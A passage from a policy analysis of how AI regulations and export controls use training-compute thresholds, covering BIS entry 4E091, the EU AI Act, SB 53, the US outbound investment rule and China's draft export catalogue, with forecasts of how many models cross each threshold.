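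BIS defended this severity by pointing out that weights are easy to copy. A terrorist group that obtained them once could use the model permanently, and others could spread the copies. BIS chose the 10^26 threshold because weights of models trained with less compute were already stored around the world and foreign suppliers offered similar models. Government experts also expected the next generation of models to make it significantly easier to carry out activities that threaten national security.

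The control extended to models that foreign companies trained abroad on advanced chips subject to American export rules. A developer in India could have needed an American licence to send its own model to Brazil. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), which reproduces the regulations, includes a note that fine-tuning or compressing such a model did not exempt it from the control. American cloud companies that helped a customer based outside the allied countries train a model of this size were also warned to ask whether the customer intended to export it.

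#### Why open weights were exempt

Export rules generally exempt published information, and the Bureau of Industry and Security gave three more specific reasons for exempting open models. It knew of no open model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It judged the best open models to be less powerful than the best closed ones, partly because developers of closed models had better unpublished methods. It also believed the benefits of publication outweighed the risks for the time being. Small research groups could study open models for safety, governments could examine their dangers, and small companies could build products such as translation software.

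Under the exemption, a company that might have been refused a licence to store a copy of its weights in a Brazilian data centre could have published the same weights for everyone, Brazil included, without one. The incentive to do so was probably weak, since few companies would give away such a valuable asset to avoid needing a licence. But the rule protected weights only as long as companies wanted to keep them secret.

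#### The comparison with the best open model

BIS added a second exemption for closed models that were no better than what anyone could download. It reasoned that a hostile government has no reason to steal a closed model if a more powerful one is freely available. The threshold would therefore have depended partly on open models, rising above 10^26 as they improved.

The wording of the entry did not quite match this explanation. It exempted a closed model if the developer had used fewer operations than someone would need to match the best open model with the most efficient published methods. The exemption therefore depended on the closed model's training compute, not its abilities. Suppose matching the best open model takes 3 × 10^25 operations, and a closed model with slightly lower test scores took 1.2 × 10^26. The closed model remains controlled even though a better one is available to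 everyone. If matching the open model instead takes 3 × 10^26, a closed developer with superior secret methods could use 2 × 10^26, produce a model more capable than the open one, and still qualify for the exemption.

This difference would have mattered by 2026. In May, American government evaluators found that the Chinese open model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier, according to Mondaq's *Choosing Between U.S. And Chinese AI Models*. In July they judged another, GLM-5.2, comparable to an American model released about six months earlier. By BIS's reasoning, controlling closed models older than that would have had little point. But under the entry's wording, a Chinese model trained with little compute might not have freed any of them from control.

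Exporters could classify their own models using official guidance or ask BIS for a decision. The entry also provided that the number of operations needed to match a given open model would not be lowered as methods improved, so a model that had qualified for the exemption would not lose it for that reason.

#### From adoption to removal

Companies did not have to comply with the control until 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the whole framework and not enforce it in the meantime. The entry stayed in the regulations. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision issued a year later, found that the framework was still legally in effect and that the announcement of non-enforcement was a rule, which the department had to submit to Congress.

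BIS removed the entry and its extension to foreign-trained models on 19 November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). For 18 months, companies had faced a licence requirement that officials had promised not to enforce. Morrison Foerster reports that the rule that removed the entry kept the worldwide reach of the corresponding provision for foreign-made chips.

### What a developer has to count

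Two developers can train similar models and get different totals under the same rule, depending on which stages they include. The main rules differ on this and on who can escape them:

| Rule | Fine-tuning | Synthetic data | Open weights | Way out above the threshold | Revenue test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 order | Unclear | Not mentioned | Covered | None | None |
| Entry 4E091 | Counts | Counts in some cases | Exempt | Comparison with the best open model | None |
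| EU AI Act | Counts | Counts | Covered | Provider can contest the presumption | None |
| SB 53 | Counts | Not mentioned | Covered | None | $500 million, for the heavier duties |

New York's amended act uses the same 10^26 threshold and $500 million revenue figure as SB 53.

Fine-tuning is further training on selected data after the main run, for example to make a model follow instructions. SB 53 counts the compute used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. Pistillo and Villalobos considered Biden's order unclear on whether fine-tuning counts. They found that fine-tuning begins to improve a language model's general performance significantly, by about 2%, once it uses 14.4% as much compute as the original training. They therefore recommended counting it when it exceeds 15%. Leaving out smaller amounts spares developers some bookkeeping, but it could let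 a developer stop the main run just below a threshold and label the remaining training as fine-tuning.

Synthetic data is text or other material that a model produces for training another model. Under a recital of the EU AI Act, part of the explanatory text that precedes its articles, training compute includes the operations used to generate such data. These operations usually add little to the total. For example, a model with 400 billion parameters needs about 8 × 10^23 operations to write a trillion tokens, which is roughly 2% of the compute in the earlier example.

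Entry 4E091 went much further by also counting the operations used to train the model that generated the data, if the data was unpublished and came from a single closed model, and if training on it took up more than 10% of the new model's operations. For example, a developer might use 4 × 10^25 operations to train a model and spend 15% of them on text from its own closed model, which had taken 7 × 10^25. The total would be at least 1.1 × 10^26, so the new model would need a licence. If the share were 9%, the total would be 4 × 10^25 and the new model would not need one.

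This rule addressed distillation, which could otherwise transfer much of a controlled model's ability to an uncontrolled model that needed far less training. But it also controlled almost any closed model distilled from a controlled one, even if it was small enough to run on a phone. BIS accepted covering too many models in order to make the threshold harder to avoid.

None of the rules explicitly mentions abandoned training runs. SB 53 refers to the "original training run" and later changes, and entry 4E091 counted all the steps in training a model. On a natural reading, a developer who abandons a run and starts again from scratch counts only the second run, while one who continues from a saved copy counts both. Small trial runs are harder to classify under the EU Act, because its recital counts activities intended to improve a model's capabilities before release, and developers use trial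 runs to choose the settings for the main run.

The EU Act counts floating-point operations, while Biden's order and SB 53 also count operations on integers. Developers train large models mainly with floating-point numbers, so the difference has mattered little so far.

### Who is responsible for a modified model

Many companies start with someone else's model and train it further. If all of them had to take on the original developer's duties, a hospital that adapted a large open model to its medical records could have to prepare reports on catastrophic risk. But exempting them all would let a company rebuild a model extensively without becoming responsible for the result.

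Under the Commission's guidelines, a company becomes the provider of a modified model if its changes use more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, this is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, far more than companies normally use for fine-tuning. If a company modifies a model with systemic risk and can't find out the original figure, it uses a third of the EU threshold instead, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. That could be much stricter than the ordinary test, so developers who keep their compute figures secret may create extra duties for their customers.

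SB 53 reaches a similar result by defining the developer narrowly. A company counts as a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations to train a model. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would also have covered anyone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

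Entry 4E091 applied to the weights, so whoever exported them needed the licence. Closed models built from open ones were exempt unless the additional training exceeded both 2.5 × 10^25 operations and 25% of the training operations. The two limits are equal at the general threshold of 10^26 operations. BIS's introduction to the rule gives the first limit as 2 × 10^25, which appears to be an error, and an exporter who relied on that figure could have misjudged whether a model was covered.

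These shares are conventions more than research findings, and BIS did not explain its 25%. Pistillo and Villalobos's experimental figure of 14.4% is lower than either official share, but a 2% improvement is a weak reason to transfer all of a developer's duties to someone else.

### Contesting the presumption, and the revenue test

A provider whose model passes the EU threshold must notify the Commission, but it can argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk because of its particular characteristics. The Commission can reject this argument. A provider whose training run produced disappointing results probably has the best case, since the underlying test compares the model with the most advanced ones. The American state laws have no such procedure, so a model trained with more than 10^26 operations counts as a frontier model even if it performs poorly.

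The Commission can designate a model below the threshold on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. The Act's criteria include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, benchmark results, and the number of users. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation once six months have passed. These powers reduce both kinds of error but make the rules somewhat less certain for providers.

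SB 53 imposes its heavier duties only on developers whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. The compute threshold of 10^26 operations already excludes most of the small companies that legislators wanted to spare. At the speed Meta achieved with Llama, that much computation would take about 70 million hours on H100 chips and cost $140 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. The companies that benefit from the revenue test are therefore mostly well-funded laboratories with few customers. Such a laboratory may have fewer staff to prepare reports, but low revenue does not make its model safer. Revenue is also a poor guide to dangers that arise inside a company before it sells anything.

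### Objections and replies

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he questioned whether regulation should depend on the cost and amount of computation or on a system's actual risks. A smaller model that is good at finding security flaws may be more dangerous than a large one that only writes harmless text. An earlier draft of the bill tried to account for this by including models that could reasonably be expected to match, on common benchmarks, the performance of a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. Legislators replaced this with tests based on compute and cost, which are easier to apply but measure danger less directly.

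Supporters reply that compute should only select models for a closer look. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* proposes using compute thresholds as a first filter for scrutiny and some precautions, with estimates of capability and risk helping to settle the more important decisions. It praises Biden's order and the EU Act for mainly using compute in this way. The reply works well for rules that lead to reports and tests, because a harmless model above the line mainly means some extra work for its developer. It works less well for entry 4E091, under which officials would presumptively refuse exports of models above the same line.

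Sandra Wachter, a legal scholar whom Pistillo and Villalobos quote, objects that a compute threshold encourages developers to stay below it without making their models less dangerous. Pistillo and Villalobos defend thresholds but accept that this can happen. They estimate that reusing an existing model, through methods such as distillation, can cut training compute by up to about 90%, and that enlarging a trained model instead of training a big one from the start can cut it by 20% to 76%. They recommend taking these savings into account, so a distilled model that took 2 × 10^25 operations to train might count as if it had taken up to 2 × 10^26.

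Counting the compute saved by distillation would close some loopholes but weaken the main argument for using compute, which is that a developer can add up operations from its records. The savings depend on the models and the method, and two experts' estimates could reasonably differ several-fold. The Bureau of Industry and Security's approach of adding the teacher model's training compute is cruder but relies on quantities that someone has recorded.

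The diffusion framework as a whole drew much broader opposition. Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) notes that Nvidia and other companies opposed it from the start, and foreign governments protested too. The Commerce Department under President Trump called it "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" in a statement quoted in Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, and argued in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the requirements would have stifled American innovation. MacKenzie's *Commerce to Repeal AI Export Controls, Hints at Replacement* reports that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, by contrast, considered the framework "an important step forward".

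The charge of complexity is fair for entry 4E091, whose exemptions required exporters to estimate what it would take to reproduce another company's model. But most of the framework concerned chips, including limits on how much computing power each country could import, and the department stopped enforcing the control on weights along with the rest before anyone had to comply. There are therefore no licence decisions to help judge whether the control would have kept weights from being stolen or only delayed legitimate transfers.

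## How training-compute thresholds drift from their purpose

The thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 operations both date from 2023 and have not changed since. As chips improve and budgets grow, more models exceed them, which tends to make the thresholds over-inclusive. Better methods make them under-inclusive, because developers need fewer operations to reach a given capability and a growing number of capable models stay below the thresholds. Capability gains that a count of training operations measures poorly or not at all, such as those from long reasoning at the time of use, have the same effect.

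### More models above the same number

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many released models would pass each threshold by the end of 2028. They projected the total computing power used for AI and then divided it among models, with these assumptions:

- the total grows about 4.1-fold a year, a weighted average of a published projection (3.4-fold) and the past growth of training compute (6.3-fold);
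- developers use 40% of the total to train released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028;
- the largest model of each year takes between 5% and 50% of that training compute;
- models within a factor of ten of the largest take roughly 90% of it, as they did in 2023.

The simulation added models to each size class until that class's share of compute ran out. It was run 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities. The table gives the median number of models released by the end of each year, with the range that contained 90% of the results.

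| End of | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) |

The method also reproduced the actual counts for 2020 to 2023 within its 90% ranges, but this is a fairly weak test because the assumptions were based partly on data from the same years. The figures are also not forecasts of how many models the law will cover. They could be too high, because some models are available only in China and the EU Act may not treat video generators as general-purpose models. They could also be too low, because the underlying database leaves out many less prominent models.

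A second forecast, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), put the number of models above 10^26 at around 30 by the start of 2027 (10 to 80 across its scenarios) and at more than 200 by 2030. The two forecasts agree fairly well for 2026, but both used Epoch AI's database, so they are not independent.

Nobody seems to have published a reliable count for late 2026. In mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models above 10^25 FLOP, close to the path Kumar and Manning forecast, and could not rule out 22 more. Newer models are harder to count. Where developers disclosed too little, Epoch AI often estimated training compute from benchmark scores, and these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It did not use this method for reasoning models, which can score well by doing more computation when they answer.

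Whether a rising count of covered models is a fault depends on the threshold's purpose. If any model trained with more than 10^26 operations is dangerous in itself, a rule that covers 81 such models is working as intended. The EU test, however, compares a model with the most advanced ones. The largest known model at the end of 2023, Google's Gemini Ultra, took about 5 × 10^25 operations to train, five times the EU threshold. Grok-3, released in February 2025, took about 46 times the threshold. The presumption of "high-impact capabilities" therefore came to cover models trained with a small fraction of the leading model's compute.

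Kumar and Manning also tested a threshold that moves with the largest training run. Their median forecast was that 14 to 16 new models a year would fall within a factor of ten of the largest run, with no upward trend from 2025 to 2028. But their medians for the fixed EU threshold imply a rise from about 22 new models in 2025 to 48 in 2028.

### The same capability from fewer operations

Researchers measure efficiency gains by comparing the training compute of models with similar capabilities. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) grouped models by estimated capability, found the first model in each group, then looked for later ones that used less compute than any before them. The compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of 2 to 400 a year, with a median of around 10. The paper calls this method "quite unreliable", because few models have both a known capability and a known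 amount of compute.

Comparing just two models can give an absurd estimate of how fast the compute needed for a given level of performance falls. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly, and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, the compute needed would fall by a factor of more than 200 million in a year.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 essay by Anson Ho, collects the main estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls. Ho's best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold. An earlier study that Ho co-wrote found a threefold yearly decline. At the high end, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* reaches its 60-fold figure by subjectively weighting the trends at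 different capability levels. According to Ho, its author's overall guess is 20-fold.

If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, it falls by a factor of g³ in three years, while a fixed threshold stays the same. The next table shows the effect for a capability that initially takes 10^26 operations. The costs assume H100 chips at $2 an hour, running at the speed Meta achieved with Llama 3.1.

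| Yearly fall | Shift over three years | Operations needed after three years | Approximate chip cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 8× | 1.3 × 10^25 | $17.5 million |
| 3× | 27× | 3.7 × 10^24 | $5 million |
| 10× | 1,000× | 10^23 | $140,000 |
| 50× | 125,000× | 8 × 10^20 | $1,100 |

Three years after a model just reaches the American thresholds, reproducing its capability would still take more compute than the EU threshold at the slowest of these rates. At Ho's central rate, it would take 10^23 operations, the level the European Commission uses to help decide whether a model is general-purpose. The bottom row is hard to believe, which is a reason not to extend the faster estimates over several years.

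*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found evidence that many of the gains in algorithmic efficiency came from increasing compute, because some methods pay off more in larger training runs. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 operations and 26 times at 3 × 10^16. If this pattern holds, efficiency could improve more slowly once training runs stop growing, and small developers would benefit less. But the evidence is thin, because the experiments used at most 10^18 operations and the paper extrapolated the results to 10^23. Epoch AI calculates that the results imply a yearly efficiency gain of about 2.2-fold at that scale.

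Ho suspects that better data accounts for most of the progress. Some of that data comes from larger models, and the estimates usually leave out the computation used to train those models. The estimates may therefore attribute progress to better methods when it came partly from computation that someone else had already done.

Two models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek make a cleaner comparison. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that V4-Pro uses 49 billion parameters per token and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, which by the usual formula took about 9.7 × 10^24 operations. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the company's September model uses 16 billion parameters per token and was trained on 45 trillion tokens, which took about 4.3 × 10^24 operations. Before later training, the newer model matched V4-Pro in knowledge, reasoning and coding. Within months, DeepSeek had therefore reached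 a similar capability with less than half the compute.

*The Closing Window* (2026) argues that if training runs below the threshold can produce dangerous models, governments have to lower it. Eventually, developers could train such models on small clusters that nobody monitors.

### Capability that the count misses

#### Reasoning at the time of use

A reasoning model writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. A user can also have a model attempt a problem many times and keep the best result. Both use computation during inference, when a finished model is running, so they add nothing to the training total.

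By the usual formula, the main training of DeepSeek's V4-Flash took about 2.5 × 10^24 operations, roughly a quarter of the total for the larger V4-Pro. When given a larger budget for thinking, V4-Flash achieved results comparable to V4-Pro's on reasoning tasks, but it did worse on tests of knowledge and on the most complex tasks for AI agents. Extra reasoning can therefore replace some training, though it can't supply facts the model never learned.

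Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, surveyed the EU AI Act, Biden's revoked executive order and the UK's voluntary approach, and found that none attaches a duty to inference. The threshold in California's SB 53, which the survey did not cover, also counts only compute used for training and later modifications. Ansari suggests that a capability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers directly might take only 10^24 in one that samples repeatedly or reasons at length. This hundredfold reduction is illustrative rather than measured, and DeepSeek's results support a much smaller one.

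Adding inference to the training total would not solve the problem. V4-Pro performs about 10^16 operations to write 100,000 tokens of reasoning, assuming roughly two operations per parameter for each token. That is about a billionth of its training compute, so even a thousand attempts at a task would hardly change the total. Counting all customers' use would give a much larger number, but it would mainly measure the model's popularity.

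#### Later training

The EU Act and SB 53 count training after the main run, but they give every operation equal weight, even though some now improve a model far more than others. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains that most language models once used about 100 times as much compute in the main run as in later training. New methods for teaching models to reason then let developers cut compute in the main run roughly tenfold without losing performance.

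In a rough example from Epoch AI, a developer who once spent $200 million on the main training run and $2 million on later training could get the same overall performance by spending $20 million on the main run and $2 million on later training. The number of operations counted under a legal threshold would fall by about the same proportion, to around a ninth. GPT-5 probably used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, yet it did better on many useful tasks, such as coding and search.

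This shift may happen only once. In September 2025, Epoch AI expected that post-training compute could not keep growing at its recent rate for much more than a year, and that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. As post-training's share of the total grows, a count of all training operations will reflect more of the compute it uses.

In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that the law could become less effective at regulating AI if developers stopped relying on ever larger pretraining runs. Developers were apparently running short of good training text, and leading models seemed to use about 15 trillion tokens. The shortage has limited developers less than Caputo feared, since DeepSeek used three times as many tokens in 2026. Caputo's legal argument has held up better. The EU Act refers to compute used for "training", and a regulator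 would have to interpret that phrase quite broadly to include the compute a model uses to reason when it is in use.

#### Distillation

A model distilled from a stronger one benefits from that model's training, which the EU Act leaves out of the new model's total.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that distillation can reduce compute several-fold across a broad range of abilities, but probably not tenfold. The savings vary greatly by task and size. The essay compares versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models that had learned from DeepSeek's reasoning model R1:

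| Model | Active parameters (billions) | AIME (competition mathematics) | MATH | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, large | 32 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, small | 7 | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, smallest | 1.5 | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter model scored nearly as high as R1 on MATH but almost a third lower on GPQA. A regulator who looked only at mathematics would overestimate how much of R1's ability distillation had transferred.

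The extra training can be very small. According to the essay, about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1. Training a model with 32 billion parameters on that many tokens adds less than 10^21 operations, which is under a ten-thousandth of the EU threshold.

### The argument against compute thresholds

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, made an early case against compute thresholds in 2024. As Ansari summarises it, Hooker called them shortsighted because they ignore improvements at the time of use and assume a stable link between training and capability. Hooker also denied that more training compute always means more risk. With the evidence since then, the argument can be set out like this:

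1. A threshold is useful only if it separates models that need scrutiny from models that do not.
2. A fixed number of training operations can do this only if it keeps corresponding to about the same capability.
3. It does not, because better methods and data change how much capability each operation adds.
4. Models also gain capability from reasoning at the time of use, from tools and from other models' outputs.
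5. A fixed threshold will therefore miss some dangerous models and cover many harmless ones.
6. Governments have better tests available, or cannot correct the number quickly enough.
7. They should therefore not rely on compute thresholds.

Strong evidence shows that efficiency is changing, though researchers disagree about the rate. Models also clearly gain capability in ways that the training-compute count leaves out, but it is harder to say how much. The claim about governments is the weakest step in the argument. A threshold that becomes outdated in three years may still be useful if officials revise it every year, and the alternatives have their own faults. A benchmark, for example, requires a finished model, and developers can train models specifically to score well on it.

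According to Kumar and Manning's summary, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler see a threshold as only a first filter, which picks out models for a closer look. On this view, regulators don't need a stable link between the number of training operations and danger, as long as most of the models that matter are above the threshold.

The reply addresses over-inclusion well but under-inclusion less well, because a model below the threshold may never get that closer look. The dispute therefore depends largely on which models a threshold misses.

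### The models of 2025 and 2026

The next table compares the training compute of six models with the thresholds. The first three figures are Epoch AI's estimates. The last three come from applying the usual formula to DeepSeek's published numbers and leave out later training.

| Model | Year | Training operations | Compared with the EU threshold | Compared with the American thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
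| Grok-3 | 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 46 times | 4.6 times |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 3.4 × 10^25 | 3.4 times | 34% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2025 | 4 × 10^24 | 40% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 9.7 × 10^24 | 97% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2026 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 25% | 2.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 2026 | 4.3 × 10^24 | 43% | 4% |

In 2025 the EU threshold worked reasonably well as a first filter for the leading models, but the American threshold of 10^26 did not. According to Epoch AI, most state-of-the-art models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. Three times Epoch's estimate for GPT-4 is about 6 × 10^25, so most were below the American threshold. Grok-3 was well above it, although Epoch thinks the model is probably inefficient for its size.

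By 2026 the EU threshold was missing capable models too. V4-Pro is just below the threshold, and later training equal to just over 3% of its main run would take it across. V4.1-Flash would need to more than double its total training compute to cross. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports that the model matches the leading closed models on most benchmarks, though not on scientific tasks that require expert knowledge. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's combined measure of capability.

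These results support the critics on followers, because companies can match an existing capability with much less compute than the first company needed to reach it. The evidence on leaders favours Heim and Koessler. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and Epoch AI concludes that compute is still the biggest factor in determining which companies can compete at the frontier. A threshold is therefore still likely to catch the first model with a new capability, if officials set it low enough, but it is much less likely to catch the models that reproduce it a few months later.

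For a reporting rule, the first model may be the most important, because a government can learn of a danger before it spreads. Later models matter more for a rule meant to keep a capability from certain countries or users. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so anyone can download a model that falls below the threshold, and no authority can recall the copies.

#### Raising or lowering the number

A compute threshold can cover weak models and miss capable ones, and moving it to correct one error makes the other worse. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise the EU threshold to 10^26, with periodic reviews. This would cut the number of models above the threshold at the end of 2028 from 165 to 81, on Kumar and Manning's median forecast. But the new threshold would be more than ten times the compute used in V4-Pro's main training run. Lowering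 the threshold to 4 × 10^24 would bring in V4.1-Flash, along with many older and weaker models.

No single compute threshold can fix this drift, because an older model may have used more compute than a newer, more capable one. The EU can partly compensate by designating models below its threshold. The European Commission notes in preliminary guidance on AI agents that a model's autonomy or tool use can decide whether it is designated. SB 53 has no comparable way to cover a model below its threshold, so the threshold determines which models are covered.

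#### Avoidance

A developer may keep a model below a threshold to escape the law or just to save money. The result is the same, and an official would find it hard to prove the motive, since saving money is an ordinary reason to use less compute. Legislators could add a general anti-avoidance clause, as many tax laws do, letting authorities disregard arrangements whose main purpose is to escape a duty. This would help against artificial arrangements but not against ordinary gains in efficiency, which probably account for more of the capable models below the threshold. The EU's power of designation is more useful here because the Commission needs to show only what the model can do and doesn't have to prove the developer's motive.

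## Rules that combine field, purpose and performance

A field name such as "AI" covers far too much, and a fixed threshold for training operations misses capable models that fall below it. Many rules therefore combine a field with purposes and numerical thresholds. The scope of such a rule depends partly on whether it joins its tests with "and" or "or".

### What "and" and "or" do to coverage

When a rule joins its tests with "and", an item has to meet all of them. Each extra test therefore narrows the rule, which misses any dangerous item that fails even one test. Joining the tests with "or" widens the rule with each extra test, because meeting one is enough, so the rule also covers every harmless item that any single test catches.

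Whether a rule joins its criteria with "and" or "or" also affects how easily a company can redesign a product to avoid it. The American chip entry of October 2022 covered chips with both a high processing score and fast links to other chips, so Nvidia kept the A800 outside it by slowing only the links. If the entry had used "or", Nvidia would have had to reduce the score as well, but the entry would also have covered the RTX 4090, a gaming card with a score above the limit.

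President Biden's 2023 order required companies to report computing clusters as well as models. A cluster had to meet all three of these conditions: its machines were in a single data centre, they had network connections of more than 100 gigabits per second, and together they could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. A company with one and a half times that capacity could therefore have avoided reporting it by dividing it equally between two data centres.

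### The American rule on outbound investment

The US Treasury's outbound investment rule, in force since 2 January 2025, restricts US investment in companies from China, including Hong Kong and Macau, in three fields: semiconductors and microelectronics, quantum information technologies, and AI. Export controls don't stop an American fund from financing such companies. The rule prohibits some investments and requires investors to notify Treasury of others within 30 days of completion. It exempts some investments, such as most purchases of publicly traded shares.

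The tests differ within the three fields. The rule prohibits investment in a Chinese company that develops a quantum computer, whatever its performance. For quantum sensors, the result depends on whether the developer designs or intends them for military, intelligence or mass-surveillance use. Investment in a company that designs any integrated circuit, even a simple one, requires at least notification, and the rule prohibits the investment if the circuit reaches the limits of export entry 3A090.a.

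For AI, the rule combines purpose and training compute:

| Result | Purpose of the AI system | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Designed exclusively for military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use, or intended by the developer for such use | More than 10^25 operations, or more than 10^24 using primarily biological sequence data |
| Notification | Designed for such use but not exclusively, or intended for cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing or the control of robots | More than 10^23 operations |
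| Neither | Any other | 10^23 operations or fewer |

A system is classified by whichever of the two columns gives the stricter result. A small face-recognition program for mass surveillance is in the prohibited class, although it took very little computing to train. A chatbot trained with 2 × 10^25 operations is also in that class, even if its developer sells it only to schools. Having both tests is sensible because a compute figure is uninformative about a small specialised system, and a general-purpose model may have no single purpose to examine.

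Treasury's 2024 proposal listed 10^24, 10^25 and 10^26 operations as possible thresholds for the prohibition, and the final rule set it at 10^25. Most of the leading Chinese models are near that threshold. The largest used roughly 2 × 10^25 operations, according to Epoch AI figures cited by ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. DeepSeek's V4-Pro is just below the threshold, so if the rule were applied to that model alone, a small amount of extra training would determine whether an American could invest in the company.

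The investor has to find out which row applies. The rule covers investors who know the relevant facts or have reason to know them, and investors are expected to make a reasonable inquiry before the deal. If the Chinese company has published the model's parameter and token counts, the investor can estimate the compute. Otherwise the investor depends on the company's answers about compute and the system's intended use.

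In December 2025 Congress wrote the programme into law through the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, part of the annual defence legislation. Until then it had rested on an executive order, which a president could revoke alone. The act adds hypersonic systems and high-performance computing as fields, although the 2025 rule already covered some supercomputers under semiconductors. It also extends the programme beyond China to Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia, and Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro. Treasury has until mid-March 2027, 450 days from 18 December 2025, to issue new regulations. The compute levels in the table apply until Treasury replaces them.

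### Lower thresholds for biological sequences

Models trained on DNA or protein sequences are usually much smaller than language models, but officials worry that they could help someone design a toxin or a pathogen. Biden's order therefore set a reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, a thousandth of its general threshold. The outbound rule lowers its prohibition threshold for these models by less, from 10^25 to 10^24, and its notification threshold is 10^23 for every kind of model.

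xTrimoPGLM, a Chinese protein model with 100 billion parameters, was trained on about a trillion tokens, which takes about 6 × 10^23 operations. That is six times the order's biological threshold but below the outbound rule's prohibition threshold of 10^24, so an investment in its developer would only require notification. The American models ESM3 (about 1.07 × 10^24 operations) and Evo 2 (about 2 × 10^24) would exceed the prohibition threshold if a Chinese company had made them, ESM3 by about 7%.

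The word "primarily" causes trouble in both rules. Suppose it means more than half of the training operations, and a Chinese company trains a model with 1.1 × 10^24 operations on protein sequences. Investment in the company is prohibited. If the company then trains the same model with another 1.2 × 10^24 operations on ordinary text, the biological share falls to 48% and the total is still far below 10^25, so the investment only requires notification, even though the model has had just as much biological training. Drafters could avoid this by counting only the operations that use biological data.

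### China's draft of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries published Announcement 48, which would add 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. Of these, 23 are in AI and the rest are in biopharmaceuticals and solar power. According to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, six of the AI technologies would be prohibited and 17 restricted. The firm sorts the AI controls by training data, sensitive use and capability.

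The data controls apply to models that provide services after training on two of China's legal classes of sensitive data. Training on "core data", the more sensitive class, would make the model's export prohibited, and training on "important data" would make it restricted. A developer that sends only the weights abroad would still need to check whether the model was trained on either class. A model is exempt from the "important data" control if the data are lawfully available to the public. It is also exempt if the important data make up no more than 0.1% of the training data and have not substantially improved core research ability in their field, the developer takes the necessary security measures, and the model's output does not reproduce the data. For a model trained on 30 trillion tokens, 0.1% is 30 billion tokens, or about 300,000 long books, so the other conditions matter a good deal.

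Some entries apply only when technology meets all three kinds of test. The National Law Review (2026), in a law firm's analysis, describes a prohibition on technology for detecting AI-generated media. It applies only if the technology has accuracy and recall of at least 95% and is used specifically or primarily for China's cross-border network-data security. Recall is the share of fakes that the detector finds. Requiring both figures is sound, because if only 1% of items are fake, a detector that labels everything genuine has 99% accuracy but zero recall. But both figures depend on the test set, and a developer can lower recall by raising the detector's threshold for labeling an item fake.

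The Chinese entries restrict AI agents, which carry out tasks by using software tools, if the agents reach certain performance levels. They prohibit agents that also have a specific or primary use in critical information infrastructure, defence or core government systems. A sensitive purpose therefore matters only if an agent already meets the performance test, whereas the American investment rule prohibits systems with a military purpose however weak they are.

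#### The three triggers for large models

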